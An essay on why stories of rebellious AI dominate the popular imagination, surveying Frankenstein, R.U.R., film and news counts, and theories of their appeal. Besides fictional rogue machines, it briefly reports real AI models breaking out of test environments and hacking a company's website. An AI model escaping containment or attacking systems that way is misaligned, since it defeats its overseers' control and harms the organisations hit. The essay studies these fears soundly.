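# Why rogue-AI stories dominate the popular imagination

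## What is a rogue-AI story, and what would explain its success?

A rogue-AI story is one in which an artificial mind escapes its makers' control and harms or fights them. The best-known examples are films. In *The Terminator* (1984), the defence network Skynet becomes self-aware and makes war on humanity. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship, murders most of the crew. The plot is much older than the computer. Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is about factory-made workers who rebel and destroy their makers. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a scientist's creature turns on him.

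People have imagined artificial minds for almost three thousand years, and for much of that time the machines in their stories were obedient. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two Cambridge researchers who study stories about AI, begin their history with the golden handmaidens that the god Hephaestus makes for his forge in Homer's *Iliad*. In *The automaton chronicles* (2018), they read the Greek tales as mostly hopeful, with servants that always obey and soldiers that never tire. They also point out that every robot rebel has a friendly counterpart, such as C-3PO in *Star Wars*. Still, they rank rebellion as the most potent fear about AI. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on four workshops that Britain's academy of sciences held with Cave and Dihal's research centre, similarly complains that a few similar stories dominate both entertainment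 and public debate, even though plenty of others exist.

### What counts as one

In a rogue-AI story, someone makes a mind, the makers lose control of it, and it harms them. "Makers" here has to mean humanity in general, since hardly any of Skynet's victims helped build it. A story that lacks any of these elements is of another kind. The Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) have minds and kill many people, but nobody on Earth made them, so the book is an alien invasion story. The battle droids of *Star Wars* are made, and they kill, but they do what their owners order, so theirs is a case of misuse by humans. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live inside a vast machine that feeds them and that they come to worship, until it breaks down. The machine never turns on anyone, so this is a story of accident.

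The distinction between accident and revolt matters most, because both involve a loss of control. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, an article on the same research, describes two forms of this loss in fiction, a tool that people cannot master and a tool that acquires agency and turns against them. Forster wrote about the first kind of tool, and Čapek wrote about the second.

Some famous cases are hard to classify. HAL looks like a clear rebel in *2001*, but the sequel, *2010*, traces the murders to conflicting orders from HAL's human superiors, which makes the story closer to one about an accident. Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* describes a recurrent film scenario in which robots "programmed or autonomously motivated" set out to destroy the human race. That wording combines two plots, since a robot that carries out a human's plan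 of conquest is a weapon rather than a rogue. Anyone counting rogue-AI films has to decide first whether to include programmed robots, because including them gives a longer list.

The definition uses "mind" rather than "machine" to include Frankenstein's creature, who is made of flesh. It also covers a large second group of milder stories, in which no war or uprising drives the plot. These can still be grim. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), a young man falls in love with Olimpia, a girl who dances beautifully and says little beyond "Ah-ah!" She never rebels against anyone, but he kills himself after learning that she is an automaton.

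### The Frankenstein complex

The fear behind the plot, that a humanlike creation will turn on its maker, is called the "Frankenstein complex". According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Frankenstein Monster*, Isaac Asimov introduced the phrase in "Little Lost Robot", a story in the March 1947 issue of *Astounding*.

The scene in which the phrase appears contains most of the later argument. Asimov's robots obey a First Law, which forbids them to harm a human being or let one come to harm. A research station has secretly ordered a few robots without the second half of that law, because ordinary ones kept dragging staff out of harmless doses of radiation. One of the altered robots hides among sixty-two normal ones, and Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, wants all sixty-three destroyed. In the story, reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), she argues that all normal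 life resents domination, and resents it more when the master is inferior. Robots are superior to people, she says, so only the First Law keeps them obedient. Her colleague Peter Bogert replies, amused, that her Frankenstein complex has "a certain justification".

So the phrase began as a tease, and the man who used it partly conceded the point. Asimov's later definition was harsher. Notes from Aberystwyth University quote him in the 1980s calling it "the unreasoning human fear of robots". Robohub's *The Original I, Robot Had a Frankenstein Complex* suggests that the harsher sense came from Eando Binder's stories about the robot Adam Link, which began in 1939. Adam, who is innocent, finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and understands why people treat him so badly. In his case the fear is prejudice. The term has carried both meanings ever since, and people still dispute whether the fear is a prejudice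 or a sound worry.

### Four hopes and four fears

Revolt is only one of the things people imagine about intelligent machines. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorts its findings into the four hopes and matching fears below. The examples are added only as illustrations.

| Hope | Paired fear | A familiar story of the fear |
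|---|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | The Cybermen of *Doctor Who*, who replaced their bodies and lost their feelings |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *WALL-E*, whose humans can barely walk |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil every desire | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other | *Her*, whose hero falls in love with an operating system |
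| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on people | *The Terminator* |

Only the last fear gives a rogue-AI story. If that plot dominates, it is more popular than stories about the other three fears and the four hopes, so "people like bad news" isn't enough to explain its success.

A hope on the left of the table turns into the fear on the right when people lose control, as Dihal sums up the finding in *AI reflections in 2019* (Rich, Rudin and colleagues, 2020), a collection of interviews. The fourth pair shows this clearly, since the hope is to command an army of tireless machines and the fear is an uprising in which nobody commands them. The other pairs fit less well. For example, a machine companion can do everything its owner asks while the owner drifts away from other people. If anyone has lost control there, it is the owner, over their own life. Still, the Royal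 Society reports an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles in which control, or the loss of it, kept recurring in films about artificial intelligence.

Cave and Dihal argue that the hope is so unstable because of what it requires of machines. People want a machine that can do everything they can do, and more. It would need intellect, and enough agency to work without instructions at every step. As Dihal puts it in the summary of a lecture, these qualities would also give machines the autonomy to choose not to fulfil our hopes. The 2018 essay describes people as wanting beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status".

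This is a good argument that a machine could refuse orders, but a weaker one that it would want to, let alone that it would want to kill anyone. Calvin noticed the gap and filled it with a claim about "all normal life", but that is an analogy with animals and people, and a sceptic would question whether it carries over to machines. The argument explains why a writer who invents a useful thinking machine can always make it revolt, but not why audiences should remember the revolts better than characters like C-3PO, who has a mind of his own and grumbles but obeys.

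### Supply, reach and recall

"Dominate" can refer to at least three things: supply (how many rogue-AI stories people make), reach (how many people encounter them), and recall (which stories people remember and cite). These measures can give very different results, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a country makes ten films about AI, five about a rogue AI and five milder. One of the rogue films is a hit with 8 million viewers, and the other four draw half a million each. The milder films draw a million each, and nobody sees more than one film. Years later a pollster asks all these viewers to name a film about AI. Three in ten of those who saw a rogue film name it, but only one in ten of those who saw a milder one do.

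- Supply: 5 films of 10, or 50%.
- Reach: 10 million viewers of 15 million, or 67%.
- Recall: 3 million namings of 3.5 million, or 86%.

If a country makes as many rogue-AI films as milder ones, but the rogue films draw twice as many viewers on average and each viewer is three times as likely to name them, people will name rogue films six times as often (1 × 2 × 3). The ratio would also be 6 to 1 in a country where studios made six rogue films for every milder one and audiences treated them all alike. Someone who looks only at which films people mention could not tell the two countries apart.

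One very successful film can also make a plot seem to dominate a culture. Without the hit, the rogue films have 2 million viewers against 5 million, and their share of recall falls from 86% to about 55%.

There is little evidence on how many people rogue-AI stories reach or how well people remember them. Bode (2024) notes in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers have catalogued the stories people tell about intelligent machines but have studied much less how audiences receive them. The closest measure of reach is a survey in *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), which asked 1,078 people in the UK about the eight hopes and fears. Uprising came third, with 44% having heard of it in the media or in conversation, behind obsolescence (55%) and ease (53%). This counts against the view that the robot revolt has crowded out every other story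 about AI. But the survey described uprising as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which mentions no rebellion or harm, so the 44% is at best a loose guide to how many people know the plot.

The same survey has a little evidence on which stories people recall. Asked to describe AI to a friend, 14 respondents mentioned fiction. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, Steven Spielberg's film about a gentle android child, and only two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues say the sample is too small for conclusions. The question also contained the words "Artificial Intelligence", which were likely to bring to mind a film with that title.

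Other evidence points the opposite way. The Royal Society found that many British newspapers and news sites use a picture of the Terminator when they discuss AI safety. TechRadar's *If we don't like it, we'll kill it* (2026) observes that people still joke about Skynet or HAL whenever a real AI model breaks out of its test environment and hacks a company's website. Researchers seem to refer to fiction differently. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, the fictional robots in AI research papers appear most often in a utopian context. The stories people recall depend on who they are, and journalists looking for a picture are not typical of everyone.

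### Four explanations and how to test them

A useful explanation has to favour rogue-AI stories over milder ones, and many accounts of why robots fascinate people don't. Oxford University Press' *Why we like a good robot story* (2020) collects several of these accounts. Ernst Jentsch, a psychologist writing in 1906, credited the uncanny feeling of not knowing whether a figure is a person or an automaton. The historian Minsoo Kang credits the way humanlike machines break categories such as living and dead. The article adds that such machines can be extreme, like the unstoppable killer or the perfect lover, because they don't have to be realistic as humans. These accounts may all be true, but C-3PO breaks Kang's categories as thoroughly as the Terminator does, and Skynet and HAL have no human body, so they are hardly uncanny in Jentsch's sense. Four other explanations might favour rogue-AI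 stories.

The **tradition** explanation is that writers repeat the plot because earlier writers made it famous. In a 1964 introduction, which the University of Michigan reproduces in its notes on him, Asimov blamed the example of Frankenstein and Rossum (the robot-maker in Čapek's play) for a science fiction in which robots endlessly "were created and destroyed their creator". If he was right, later stories should contain recognisable borrowings, imitations should cluster after each hit, and cultures that developed without Shelley and Čapek should tell fewer stories of revolt. Independent inventions of the same plot would count against this explanation, as would good evidence that imitators copied friendly robots just as eagerly. Tradition also can't explain the revolt plot's appeal by its being first, because Homer's helpful golden handmaidens are some 2,500 years older than Frankenstein's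 creature.

**Memorability.** Psychologists use "content bias" to mean a tendency to remember or pass on some information more than other information because of what it says. Two examples are negativity bias, which favours bad news over good, and threat bias, which favours information about danger over other bad news. The usual test is the transmission chain, an experiment in which each person retells a story to the next. The ideal version would start with two stories about a machine, identical except for whether the machine is dangerous, and compare how well they survive retelling. If both survived equally well, that would count against memorability as an explanation for the success of rogue-AI stories. Most existing experiments used stories unrelated to AI, so applying even a strong result to rogue-AI stories requires a further inference. Memorability also mainly affects which stories people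 recall, and could have no effect on how many are produced.

Rogue-AI stories may be common because they sell. The Royal Society gives two reasons why they might: storytelling favours conflict, so a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull story, and studios approve new films by looking at past ones. Dihal makes the first point about Asimov, whose robots obey built-in laws of conduct: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" But conflict doesn't require a rebel machine. It can also come from people, including people who misuse machines. One test of the commercial explanation is whether rogue-AI films earn more than milder AI films with similar budgets. If films about friendly robots earn as much, commerce can still explain why films contain conflict, but not why the machine has to start it.

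Rogue-AI stories may be popular because the danger is real and people sense it. The mathematician I. J. Good, in a passage that *Should we be afraid of AI?* quotes, wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. Two findings would support this explanation: that the plot becomes more popular as real machines become more capable, and that people who understand the technology share the fear. One difficulty is that Čapek's robots rebelled before anyone had built an electronic computer. Another is that being well founded is evidently not enough to make a fear popular. The Royal Society lists bias in automated decisions and the loss of privacy among the issues that already cause trouble, and remarks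 that they are harder to turn into compelling stories.

Opinion surveys are a weak test of this last explanation. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* surveyed 330 people who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and found that the public fears AI getting out of control. That fear could come from thinking about the risk or from seeing films like *The Terminator*. Separating the two would require comparing people who know these stories with people who don't.

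## How much fiction about AI is about rogue AI?

*Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025), a short video from Germany's international broadcaster DW, has a title that expresses the common view of AI in fiction. "Almost always" is a claim about how many of the films made about AI have a villainous AI, which can be checked by counting.

The Royal Society's 2018 report concludes that popular portrayals of AI in the English-speaking West tend to be either exaggeratedly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. In the optimistic ones, AI cures diseases and frees everyone from work, and in the pessimistic ones it enslaves or destroys humanity. The report's press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), went further and asked why Western stories "predominantly show hyper-aggressive figures like the Terminator". If the report is right, a count of portrayals should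 find many very good machines as well as very bad ones, whereas the press release implies that the bad ones far outnumber the good.

Paula Murphy, who examined more than 50 films for a book, reports in The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* that fear of AI has stayed "remarkably consistent" since the 1950s. Films linked it first to the Cold War, then to the space race, video games and the internet. This shows that the fear persisted, but not that most of the films expressed it.

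### What goes on the list

Anyone who counts AI films has to decide what an AI film is, and the lists vary widely. Kurpicz-Briki reports in *Threat, liberation and relationship*, an article about a book by the researcher Nadine Hammele, that a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film database IMDb returned 735 titles in 2020. For *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) searched IMDb for keywords about robots and AI and ended up with 113 films. Their list includes *Edward Scissorhands*, *The Imitation Game* (a biopic of the mathematician Alan Turing) and *Short Circuit 2*, but not *Short Circuit*.

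While compiling a list of films and television shows for *What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?*, Noessel (2018) ran into most of the other problems. Long franchises such as *Terminator* get too much weight, because each sequel counts as another film. He left out comedies like *Austin Powers*, since it's hard to tell which parts of a joke robot belong to the story. Many stories also contain both good and evil AIs. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* has Ultron, who wants to wipe out humanity, and JARVIS, Friday and Vision, who help to save it. Noessel judged whole stories instead of individual characters, reasoning that audiences take their lesson from the story. A film with only evil AIs suggests that people should avoid AI, while a film with both suggests something more complicated, perhaps that people should avoid whatever made the evil one evil.

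### Counting films

The largest count comes from Stat Significant, a newsletter that applies statistics to popular culture. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a model trained to find films with an AI character among more than 24,000 Wikipedia summaries and classify the character as humanity's friend or foe. The AI is villainous in roughly half of the films that have one, a share that has hardly changed in seventy years. AI characters became much more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and they now appear in nearly 15% of mainstream films. Noessel's list shows a similar jump after 2010.

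Those two findings together explain part of the popular impression. Half of 15% is 7.5%, so about one mainstream film in thirteen now has an AI villain. Regular filmgoers see far more AI villains than in the 1970s, even though the mix of friendly and hostile AIs is the same. They also see far more friendly AIs, which is hard to reconcile with the "almost always" view.

The 50% figure may be unreliable because the model may have mislabelled some films. Suppose 70% of AI films had a villainous AI and the model mislabelled one in five films of each kind. The measured share would be 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If the true share were 30%, the measured share would be 38%. Such errors pull the figure towards 50% and flatten any trend over time. Random guessing would have produced about 50% for every decade since the 1950s, which is close to the actual result. The newsletter gives no error rate,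 so the figure needs support from other counts.

The model also worked from summaries rather than films. A summary has to mention a computer that murders the crew, but it can easily leave out one that opens the doors. The model therefore probably missed more helpers than villains, in which case the true share of villains is below half.

The labels also don't match the definition of a rogue-AI story. "Villainous" covers machines that only carry out a human villain's orders, and it can miss rebels the audience sympathizes with. The replicants of *Blade Runner* are artificial people who escape, and one of them kills the man who designed them, yet many viewers end up on their side. A model that has to choose between friend and foe will get some of these rebels wrong either way. Neither label fits all of *Terminator 2*, which the newsletter itself mentions, because a heroic AI fights an evil one.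 The newsletter also says there is about a 50% chance that a film's AI "will seek our annihilation", which goes beyond what the model measured, since many villains want less than that.

Counts by human coders cover fewer works and include slightly more friendly robots than hostile ones. Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed 34 popular films and franchises with robot characters, treating each franchise as one item, which avoids counting sequels separately. They found the polarisation that the Royal Society describes. Films tended to emphasise either a robot's extreme social skills or its violent and destructive motives, and human characters mostly ended up as the robot's friends or enemies. Sociable robots were slightly more common than violent ones.

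Hammele's book covers films from Europe, North America and Australia made between the 1970s and the 2010s. She used a narrow definition of AI, which left out cyborgs and robots from alien planets, and sorted the stories into three groups that Kurpicz-Briki summarises:

- Threat: an AI endangers society as a whole (15 films) or individuals (14 films).
- Liberation: an AI tries to get free of people who want to imprison, reprogramme or destroy it. In 11 films it is like an adult and in 10 like a child or teenager.
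- Relationship: a person and an AI are lovers (13 films), parent and child (3) or friends (4).

If no film belongs to more than one group, the set has 70 films, and 41% of them are about a threat. The AI is evil in those films, good in the liberation films, and harder to judge in the relationship films, so the claim that AI is "almost always the bad guy" is far from true of this set.

The share of rogue-AI stories could still be higher than 41%, because a machine can be a rogue even if the audience is cheering for it. If all 21 liberation films had such a machine, the share would be 50 films out of 70, or 71%. That is surely too high. The robot hero of *Short Circuit*, for example, mostly runs away from the people who want to take him apart, and some of the threatening machines in the other group may only be following orders. The share depends heavily on what counts as rogue, but the complaint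 that fictional AI always rebels is more justified than the complaint that it is always evil.

Hammele also found that dangerous machines in fiction from the 1970s to the 1990s were mainly strong or hard to destroy, while those of the 2010s relied more on cunning, manipulation and their connections to networks.

The most popular films are even more likely to show helpful machines. IMDb tags 186 feature films released between 2014 and 2024 with "artificial intelligence". The most popular from each year, by the site's mid-2025 ranking, make a list of eleven. In *Interstellar*, *Rogue One*, two Spider-Man films and *Avengers: Endgame*, the machines help the heroes. Only three of the eleven have a machine that threatens humanity on its own initiative: *Age of Ultron*, the comedy *Superintelligence* and the 2023 *Mission: Impossible*, in which a program called the Entity corrupts the world's information.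 Two of the three came out in 2020 or later, but eleven films are too few to show a trend.

If the count included only films in which the AI drives the plot, many helpers would probably drop out, such as the voice in Spider-Man's suit, and most villains would stay. People may have only such films in mind when they say that AI films are always about evil AI. Even among these films, "almost always" would be too strong, because the 41 liberation and relationship films are about their AIs too, as are *Her*, *WALL-E* and *Bicentennial Man*.

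Friendly machines are also more common than peaceful plots. The droids of *Star Wars* are loyal, but they spend nearly every film in the middle of a war. Because the machines didn't start that war, *Star Wars* is neither a rogue-AI story nor a milder one. The same is true of many superhero films. Even if half of all screen AIs are friendly, then, well under half of AI films may be milder stories. None of these counts separates friendly machines from peaceful plots, which matters because a viewer who remembers "robots and explosions" could be remembering a rogue-AI film or one like *Star Wars*.

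### Counting words

A computer can also sort the plots by their language, without anyone deciding in advance what counts as hostile. Peiro and colleagues ran the IMDb synopses of their 113 films, 565 pages in all, through a program called Alceste, which cuts a text into short passages and groups those that use similar words. The researchers then named each of the six resulting groups based on its vocabulary.

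| Group | Share of classified text | Some typical words | Films that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27.07% | grab, fire, door, shoot, truck | the *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22.11% | ship, fight, rebel, imperial, falcon | the *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 16.81% | human, created, artificial, scientist | *Blade Runner*, *Morgan* |
| Production | 13.95% | tell, must, need, enigma | *Interstellar*, *The Imitation Game* |
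| Rule | 11.78% | ask, answer, matrix, phone | the *Matrix* trilogy, *Eagle Eye* |
| Institution | 8.28% | computer, soviet, president, military | *WarGames*, *2001* |

The percentages are shares of text, so the first two rows don't mean that 27% of AI films have a hostile AI and 22% a helpful one. A film with a long synopsis counts for more than a film with a short one, and a single film can contribute passages to several groups, as *Blade Runner* does. The program classified only 73% of the passages, so the antagonist group makes up about 20% of all the text and the support group about 16%.

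The words are a bigger problem. "Grab", "door", "shoot" and "truck" describe a chase with guns, and none of them has to do with AI. One of the sample passages for the antagonist group, from *RoboCop*, shows a human criminal and a police officer shooting at each other. Another, from *Terminator 2*, shows the reprogrammed Terminator in a supportive role, pushing a boy to safety. The support group's typical words come from space battles. They include "rebel", but the rebels are the people and droids fighting the Empire.

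Several of the most famous rogues are in neither group. HAL is under "institution", with a sample passage in which he plays chess and wishes an astronaut a happy birthday. So is Colossus, the American defence computer that takes over the world in *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. The machines of *The Matrix* are under "rule". Adding those two groups to the antagonists would give 47% of the classified text, which is close to the newsletter's half, but the agreement means little when the groups are this mixed. The list also has ten *Star Wars* films and six *Terminator* films, so the gap between the top two rows reflects those two franchises and the length of their synopses more than it reflects AI in cinema.

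The exercise does show that the films contain much more than friends and foes. Half of the classified text belongs to the other four groups, which cover how people came to make the machines, or how governments and systems run on them.

The Royal Society's evidence that control is a recurring motif in AI films also came from counting words. The analysis of film subtitles was by Gabriel Recchia, whose chapter "The Fall and Rise of AI" appeared in *AI narratives*, edited by Cave, Dihal and Sarah Dillon. The result fits the Royal Society's own public discussions of machine learning, in which people's attitudes depended on how much control they thought humans would have. But it doesn't show how many films are about revolt, because characters talk about control when a machine rebels, breaks down or is stolen by a villain, and also when it does as it is told. Subtitles also record only speech, so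 the count may miss robots that attack people without saying much.

### The news

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) found that optimistic *New York Times* articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one between January 1986 and mid-2016, so newspapers probably weren't the source of the gloomy impression for most of the recent past. The study covered every article the paper published in that period, more than 3 million in all, and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and the ratings were averaged for each article. Both optimistic and pessimistic coverage rose steeply after 2009.

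The workers also marked specific hopes and worries. One worry was loss of control, which the researchers illustrated with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*, so in effect they were looking for the rogue-AI plot in the news. It appeared in only 231 paragraphs, fewer than 3%, but the share of articles about AI that expressed it more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Some of these paragraphs were probably marked by mistake, because one worker's vote was enough. When the researchers checked that rule on another worry, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Still, Reddit comments showed a similar rise between 2010 and 2015.

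So press coverage of AI was mostly optimistic, while fear of losing control was growing from a very low base. The count stops in 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT came out, so the ratio shouldn't be applied to today's coverage. In 2016 an article about losing control of AI was almost certain to be speculation, but by 2026 reporters could write about real models that had broken out of their test environments, as TechRadar did.

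### What people and machines remember

Counts of films put hostile machines at around half, with careful hand counts a little lower. Influence is harder to measure. Stat Significant ranked AI films by how often other Wikipedia pages refer to them. *2001*, which was well ahead of its time, ranks high, along with science fiction from the decade or so after *Star Wars*, such as *Alien*, *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*, and recent franchise films, especially Marvel's. These films include many murderous machines, but also the friendly C-3PO and R2-D2. Wikipedia references are also a rough measure, since a page may mention *Star Wars* for its music or box office.

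*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tests robot ethics using a language model's recall of books and films, rather than the works themselves. The model listed 824 titles in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, including films, television, novels and 95 science books. For each title, it described the key moments, what the machine did and what else it could have done. People then judged a sample of 51 of these dilemmas. They approved of WALL-E's decision to look after the seedling he finds on a ruined Earth, but not of HAL's refusal to let an astronaut back into the ship. Overall, the fictional machines did what people would have wanted only 21.2% of the time.

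That is far worse than the film counts suggest, if about half of screen AIs are friendly. The comparison is partly unfair, because the researchers asked for moments of moral decision, and a droid that only translates may never face one. A model's memory also differs from a person's, though it comes from what people have written, and it can be wrong. In the model's version of *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself. With those cautions, the result is a hint that many well-behaved machines are left out when the stories are retold.

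Some critics start with famous films. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, chose nine films with at least 200,000 IMDb votes each and connected the dystopian classics among them to pessimism about technology. This is a reasonable way to study influential films, but it can't show how typical they are.

If studios have made about as many films about friendly machines as hostile ones over the past seventy years, the number of films can't explain why people think of the Terminator first. The explanation must be partly that films about hostile machines drew larger audiences at the box office, and mostly that people remember them better.

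The supply of rogue-AI stories still explains part of their dominance. If writers spread their films evenly over Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears, one AI film in eight would be about an uprising. Even excluding villains that only follow orders, the real share is likely to be a good deal higher, so writers seem to favour this plot over any other single one, though not over all the others combined.

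## What did Shelley, Čapek and Wells each add to the plot?

Older stories about artificial servants often weren't about rebellion. In Greek legend, golden handmaidens hold up the lame Hephaestus as he walks, and the bronze giant Talos guards Crete by throwing rocks at strange ships, until the sorceress Medea tricks him and drains the fluid that keeps him alive. In the best-known story about a golem, a clay man brought to life by holy words, a rabbi makes one to protect the Jews of Prague. Golems could be dangerous, but not always because they rebelled. In a version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem obeys its owner to the end, but it grows a little every day, until he can no longer reach the word on its forehead that keeps it alive. He orders it to pull off his boots, rubs out a letter when it bends down, and dies under the falling clay. Some people did worry about servants getting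 loose, though not servants they had made. An article in The Conversation about masters and slaves in stories of AI mentions the angels and demons that sixteenth-century magicians tried to summon in a special language. A magician who got the language wrong could lose control of them and die.

### Shelley's abandoned creature

Mary Shelley began *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* in 1816, when she was eighteen, after Lord Byron suggested that everyone in their party near Geneva write a ghost story. The novel came out anonymously in January 1818. The publisher printed only 500 copies, according to notes on the text by students and staff at Marymount University.

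Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, discovers how to give life to dead matter. He builds a man eight feet tall, because small parts would slow the work, and one November night the man opens his eyes. Victor has worked on him for nearly two years and picked his features to be beautiful, but he finds the moving creature so horrible that he runs out of the room. That night the creature comes to Victor's bed, grins and holds out a hand, and Victor runs away again. When he finds his rooms empty the next day, he claps his hands for joy and doesn't ask where the creature could have gone.

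The creature tells the next part himself, when he catches up with Victor on a glacier in the Alps. Villagers drove him off with stones. He hid in a shed beside a cottage and watched the family through a crack in the wall. When he realised how poor they were, he stopped stealing their food and began cutting firewood for them at night. He learned to speak by listening to them, and then to read. After many months he introduced himself to the blind old father, who was kind to him, but the son came home and beat him with a stick. The creature could have torn the young man apart, but he ran away, and the family left for good. He then declared war on the human species and burned down the empty cottage. Even after that he saved a girl from drowning, and her companion shot him.

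The creature commits his first murder only after all of this. Near Geneva he grabs a small boy, Victor's brother, hoping to bring him up as a friend, and strangles him when the boy says he is a Frankenstein. He also plants evidence on Justine, the family's servant, and she is executed for the murder. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," he tells Victor.

The only evidence for the creature's early goodness is his own word, given while he is asking for a favour. Victor later warns a friend that the creature is eloquent and not to be trusted. But Victor never disputes the facts, though he has every reason to. What happened at the cottage also doesn't excuse the murder of a child who had nothing to do with it. The creature admits this at the end of the book, when he stands over Victor's body and hates himself.

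The creature asks Victor to make him a mate as ugly as himself, and promises that the two of them will live in the wilds of South America. Victor accepts that he owes him this much, but begins to worry when he has half finished the female, in a hut in the Orkney Islands. She will have a mind of her own, and she hasn't promised anything. She may be far more vicious than the male, or they may hate each other. Worst of all, they may have children, and then "a race of devils" could threaten the existence of the human species. Victor decides that he has no right to take that risk for his own peace, and he tears the body to pieces while the creature watches through the window. The creature then kills Victor's best friend and, on Victor's wedding night, his wife.

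This is as close as Shelley gets to the modern plot about a war between species. Victor's point about the promise is good, because an agreement with one independent mind doesn't bind another. But his precaution leads directly to two murders, and Shelley leaves open whether the danger was ever real. Although the creature talks of war on humanity, the three people he kills are all close to Victor.

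### What went wrong in *Frankenstein*?

Many readers take *Frankenstein* as a warning against playing God, but that doesn't explain why the creature spends months cutting firewood before he hurts anyone. Shelley had no need to include those months if making him was the whole crime. The subtitle does support the warning, since it compares Victor to Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Shelley also wrote in the introduction to the 1831 edition that any attempt to "mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world" would have frightful results.

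The reading that neglect is to blame explains those chapters much better. Its best evidence is on the 1818 title page, where Shelley quotes Adam's complaint to God in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, beginning "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay". Adam is asking what his maker owes him. The Marymount notes add that the Greek poet Hesiod's Prometheus looked after human beings, whereas Victor abandons the person he has made. But Victor is only one of many people who reject the creature, including villagers and a gentle family that has been benefiting from his work. A more dutiful maker would have helped, but he might not have prevented everything.

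Shelley's revisions make it harder to decide whether Victor or fate is to blame. In 1831 she removed the quotation from Milton and made Victor less the cause of his own disaster and more a victim of fate. Readers who disagree about this may just have read different editions.

Some critics, including Ellen Moers in the 1970s, read the novel as a story about birth. Shelley's life makes this reading plausible. Her mother died days after giving birth to her, and her own first baby died in 1815, the year before she started the book. Victor's disgust on first seeing the creature also resembles a parent's horror at a newborn. The reading explains the emotional force of that scene well, but it is less helpful for Victor's argument against making a female creature, in which he is thinking about the rest of humanity.

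Shelley's main addition to the old stories is the creature's side of the argument. Talos and the golem never tell their makers what they think of them, but the creature in *Frankenstein* does so for several chapters and wins some of the argument. Shelley's circle did not present the book as a forecast. Her husband Percy, writing the 1818 preface in her voice, denied any serious belief in the science and said that the impossible event gives the imagination a good point of view for "the delineating of human passions".

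### Čapek's manufactured workers

Victor makes one creature and regrets it, while the characters in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* make hundreds of millions and sell them. Čapek wrote the play in 1920, and the National Theatre in Prague staged it in January 1921. Jordan reports in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* that it was immediately translated into more than thirty languages.

Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), in the English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, opens in the office of a Robot factory, where the general manager, Domin, explains the business to a visitor. Old Rossum, a physiologist, discovered a substance that behaved like living matter but had a different chemistry. He wanted to prove that God was unnecessary, and after ten years he produced a man who lived for three days. Young Rossum, an engineer, simplified the design by leaving out whatever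 a worker doesn't need, such as feeling happy or wanting to play the piano. The factory mixes the paste for a thousand Robots at a time in a kneading trough, prepares their livers and brains in vats and spins their nerves in a mill. Each Robot costs 150 dollars, including clothes, does the work of two and a half people and wears out within about twenty years.

The first robots were made of a kind of flesh. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Čapek, Karel* quotes Čapek insisting that they were not artificial "in the mechanical sense". The word "robot" came from his brother Josef, a painter. Karel had thought of calling the workers "Labors" but didn't like the name much. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Robot the Most Famous Czech Celebrates 100 Years* retells the story that Josef kept painting and muttered "Name them Robots" through the brush in his mouth. The Czech *robota* means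 forced labour, the kind that serfs owed their lord.

The visitor, Helena Glory, has come on behalf of a Humanity League that wants to free the Robots. She refuses to believe that Domin's typist is a Robot, then mistakes the human managers for Robots and offers them the League's help. They ask whether it might send them a theatre or an orchestra. Roslynn Haynes, in a book excerpt published by Literary Hub, thinks that Čapek made the scientists so alike on purpose, as if they too had come off the assembly line. Domin tells Helena that the Robots are meant to end poverty. Within ten years, he says, goods will cost almost nothing and people will have nothing to do but perfect themselves.

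By the second act, ten years have passed. American workers have smashed Robots to save their jobs, and people have armed Robots against the workers. Governments have bought Robots as soldiers, and one Robot army has killed 700,000 civilians, apparently on the orders of its human commander. Women have stopped having babies. All of this happens before the Robots revolt, so this part of the play is about people misusing obedient machines.

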